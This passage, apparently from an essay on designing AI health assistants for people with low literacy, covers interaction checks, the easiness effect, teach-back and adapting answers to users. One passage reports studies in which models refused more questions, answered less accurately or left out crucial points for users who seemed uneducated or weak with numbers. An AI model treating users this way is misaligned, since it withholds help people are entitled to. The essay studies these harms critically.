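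The prediction could also be wrong. Strong readers may already check answers in other ways, so an extra link might add little for them. A red background could help weak readers more, because it marks one figure in a paragraph they would otherwise skim. But they would need to know what the colour means and have an easy next step, such as a button that sends the question to a pharmacist.

Developers can also reduce the user's work. Software could compare every drug named in a conversation with a database of interactions before the assistant replies. The woman wouldn't have to open a link, interpret a percentage or suspect anything. This check would cover only the dangers its designers had foreseen, but it would protect good and poor readers alike. Asking a caregiver to approve each answer also reduces the user's work, but the caregiver may be no better at spotting the error.

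### Plain language and the easiness effect

Plain language is the most obvious help for someone who reads with difficulty, but it can also make people too sure of their own judgment. In *The Seduction of Easiness* (Scharrer et al., 2012), people without medical training read easy or difficult texts arguing for a medical claim. Those who read the easy texts were more likely to accept the claim and felt better able to judge it without an expert's help.

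*When Science Becomes Too Easy* (Scharrer and colleagues, 2017) found the same pattern with real articles. After reading articles written for the public, people agreed more with the claims and were more confident in their own judgment than after reading articles written for experts. They also thought they depended less on experts. The researchers call this the *easiness effect*.

A reader under the easiness effect, unlike someone who defers, believes she has weighed the reasons herself, and she may be less inclined to ask anyone else. If the assistant wrongly wrote, "Warfarin thins your blood. Ibuprofen is a mild painkiller. They are fine together", the woman might understand every word and see no need to call a pharmacist. Kim and colleagues raise a similar concern that the clarity of explanations may itself lead people to rely on them too much.

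Medical advice should not be made hard to read. Difficult text may make confident readers cautious, but it can shut out weak readers, who may miss the warning along with everything else. Experiments on the easiness effect have mostly involved people who could read the difficult version, so they provide little evidence about people who couldn't.

An assistant can also use plain language to explain what readers can't judge for themselves. "Ibuprofen can make you bleed if you take warfarin. You can't feel this bleeding at first. Ask a pharmacist before you take any painkiller" is as easy to read as the false version. In another experiment, Scharrer and colleagues (2014) found that telling people a topic was complex and controversial could weaken the easiness effect. A sentence like "This is hard to judge without your medical records" might also weaken it when an assistant gives advice.

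### Asking the user to say it back

Doctors and nurses use *teach-back* to check whether they have explained something clearly. A nurse might say, "I want to be sure I explained this well. What will you do if you get a headache?" The patient answers in her own words, and the nurse corrects any misunderstanding and asks again. Asking "Do you understand?" is much less useful, because a patient who is confused or embarrassed can just say yes.

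*Closing the Loop* (Schillinger and colleagues, 2003) recorded visits between 38 doctors and 74 patients with diabetes and low health literacy. The doctors checked whether patients had understood only about one in eight of the new ideas they introduced. Patients whose doctors did check had about nine times the odds of having well-controlled blood sugar. That estimate is extremely uncertain (95% confidence interval about 1 to 75), and doctors who checked may have been better in other ways. Later reviews mostly report that teach-back, in which patients explain in their own words what they were told, improves their knowledge and recall, but the evidence that it improves their health is less consistent.

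This record is valuable because it includes people with low literacy, who are missing from most experiments on AI. But teach-back tests whether a patient has understood the advice, not whether the advice is right. The nurse already knows that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin. If an assistant gave the wrong advice and asked the woman to repeat it, she might answer, "I can take ibuprofen with my warfarin", and the assistant would confirm that she had understood. Repeating the claim might also make her more likely to believe it.

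An assistant often answers a question that the user didn't quite ask, and teach-back could still help by exposing this. If she restated the answer as "so i take it for my head where i fell", her words would reveal the fall. Nobody appears to have measured how often such a restatement exposes an assistant's mistake.

Teach-back also requires the skill that less articulate users lack. A person with aphasia may understand the advice but be unable to repeat it, and speech recognition may garble what she does say. A nurse can ask her to point to the right pill instead, and an assistant could show her pictures to choose from. Someone who is panicking may have no patience for the exercise, so an assistant should give urgent instructions first.

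### Should an assistant adapt to how a user writes?

An assistant could use a person's messages to guess how well she reads and expresses herself, and adapt its replies. The case for this is strong, because a four-paragraph answer doesn't suit someone who can follow only short sentences. The health workers in Rajasthan could use their chatbot largely because it accepted speech and suggested questions. Different people may also need different safeguards. Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing made people who enjoy mental effort like the system less, but had no such effect on the others. They suggest stricter designs for people who enjoy effort less.

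However, guessing from a message whether someone has trouble reading would produce many mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users have real difficulty reading. A detector that spotted 80% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of everyone else would flag 80 people who have difficulty and 90 who don't. Some of the 90 would be good readers typing hastily on a phone. The detector would also miss people who had asked a relative or another program to tidy up their message.

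A mistake matters more if the assistant changes the substance of its answer. In experiments by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, models refused more questions or answered them less accurately when a description made the user seem uneducated. Models tested by Cahyono left out crucial points for users who found numbers difficult. Developers who ask a model to adapt may get more of this behaviour, even if they only want shorter sentences. The user could not tell, because she never sees the reply that someone else would have received.

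Adapting answers without telling the user also takes a decision away from her. A woman who writes poor English may want the full technical answer so that she can translate it or show it to her daughter, who is a nurse. The older people who objected to needing a relative's approval were objecting to a system built on assumptions about what they could manage, not to help itself.

Developers can avoid much of this by letting people choose the form of the answer while keeping its essential content the same. Everyone could get a short reply that starts with the most important warning, with buttons to get more detail, change the language or hear it read aloud. The woman with the headache and a pharmacist would then see the same first sentence about bleeding. The assistant could also offer extra checks whenever a question involves medicines, because the danger depends more on the drugs than on her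 spelling.

Even adaptation that people choose can make mistakes harder to notice. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people overlooked more mistakes in the parts of a plan that reflected their stated preferences. An answer in the woman's own language, at her reading level and about her headache may be the first medical advice in years that seems meant for her. She would understand it more easily than any other version, but she might also be less likely to doubt it.
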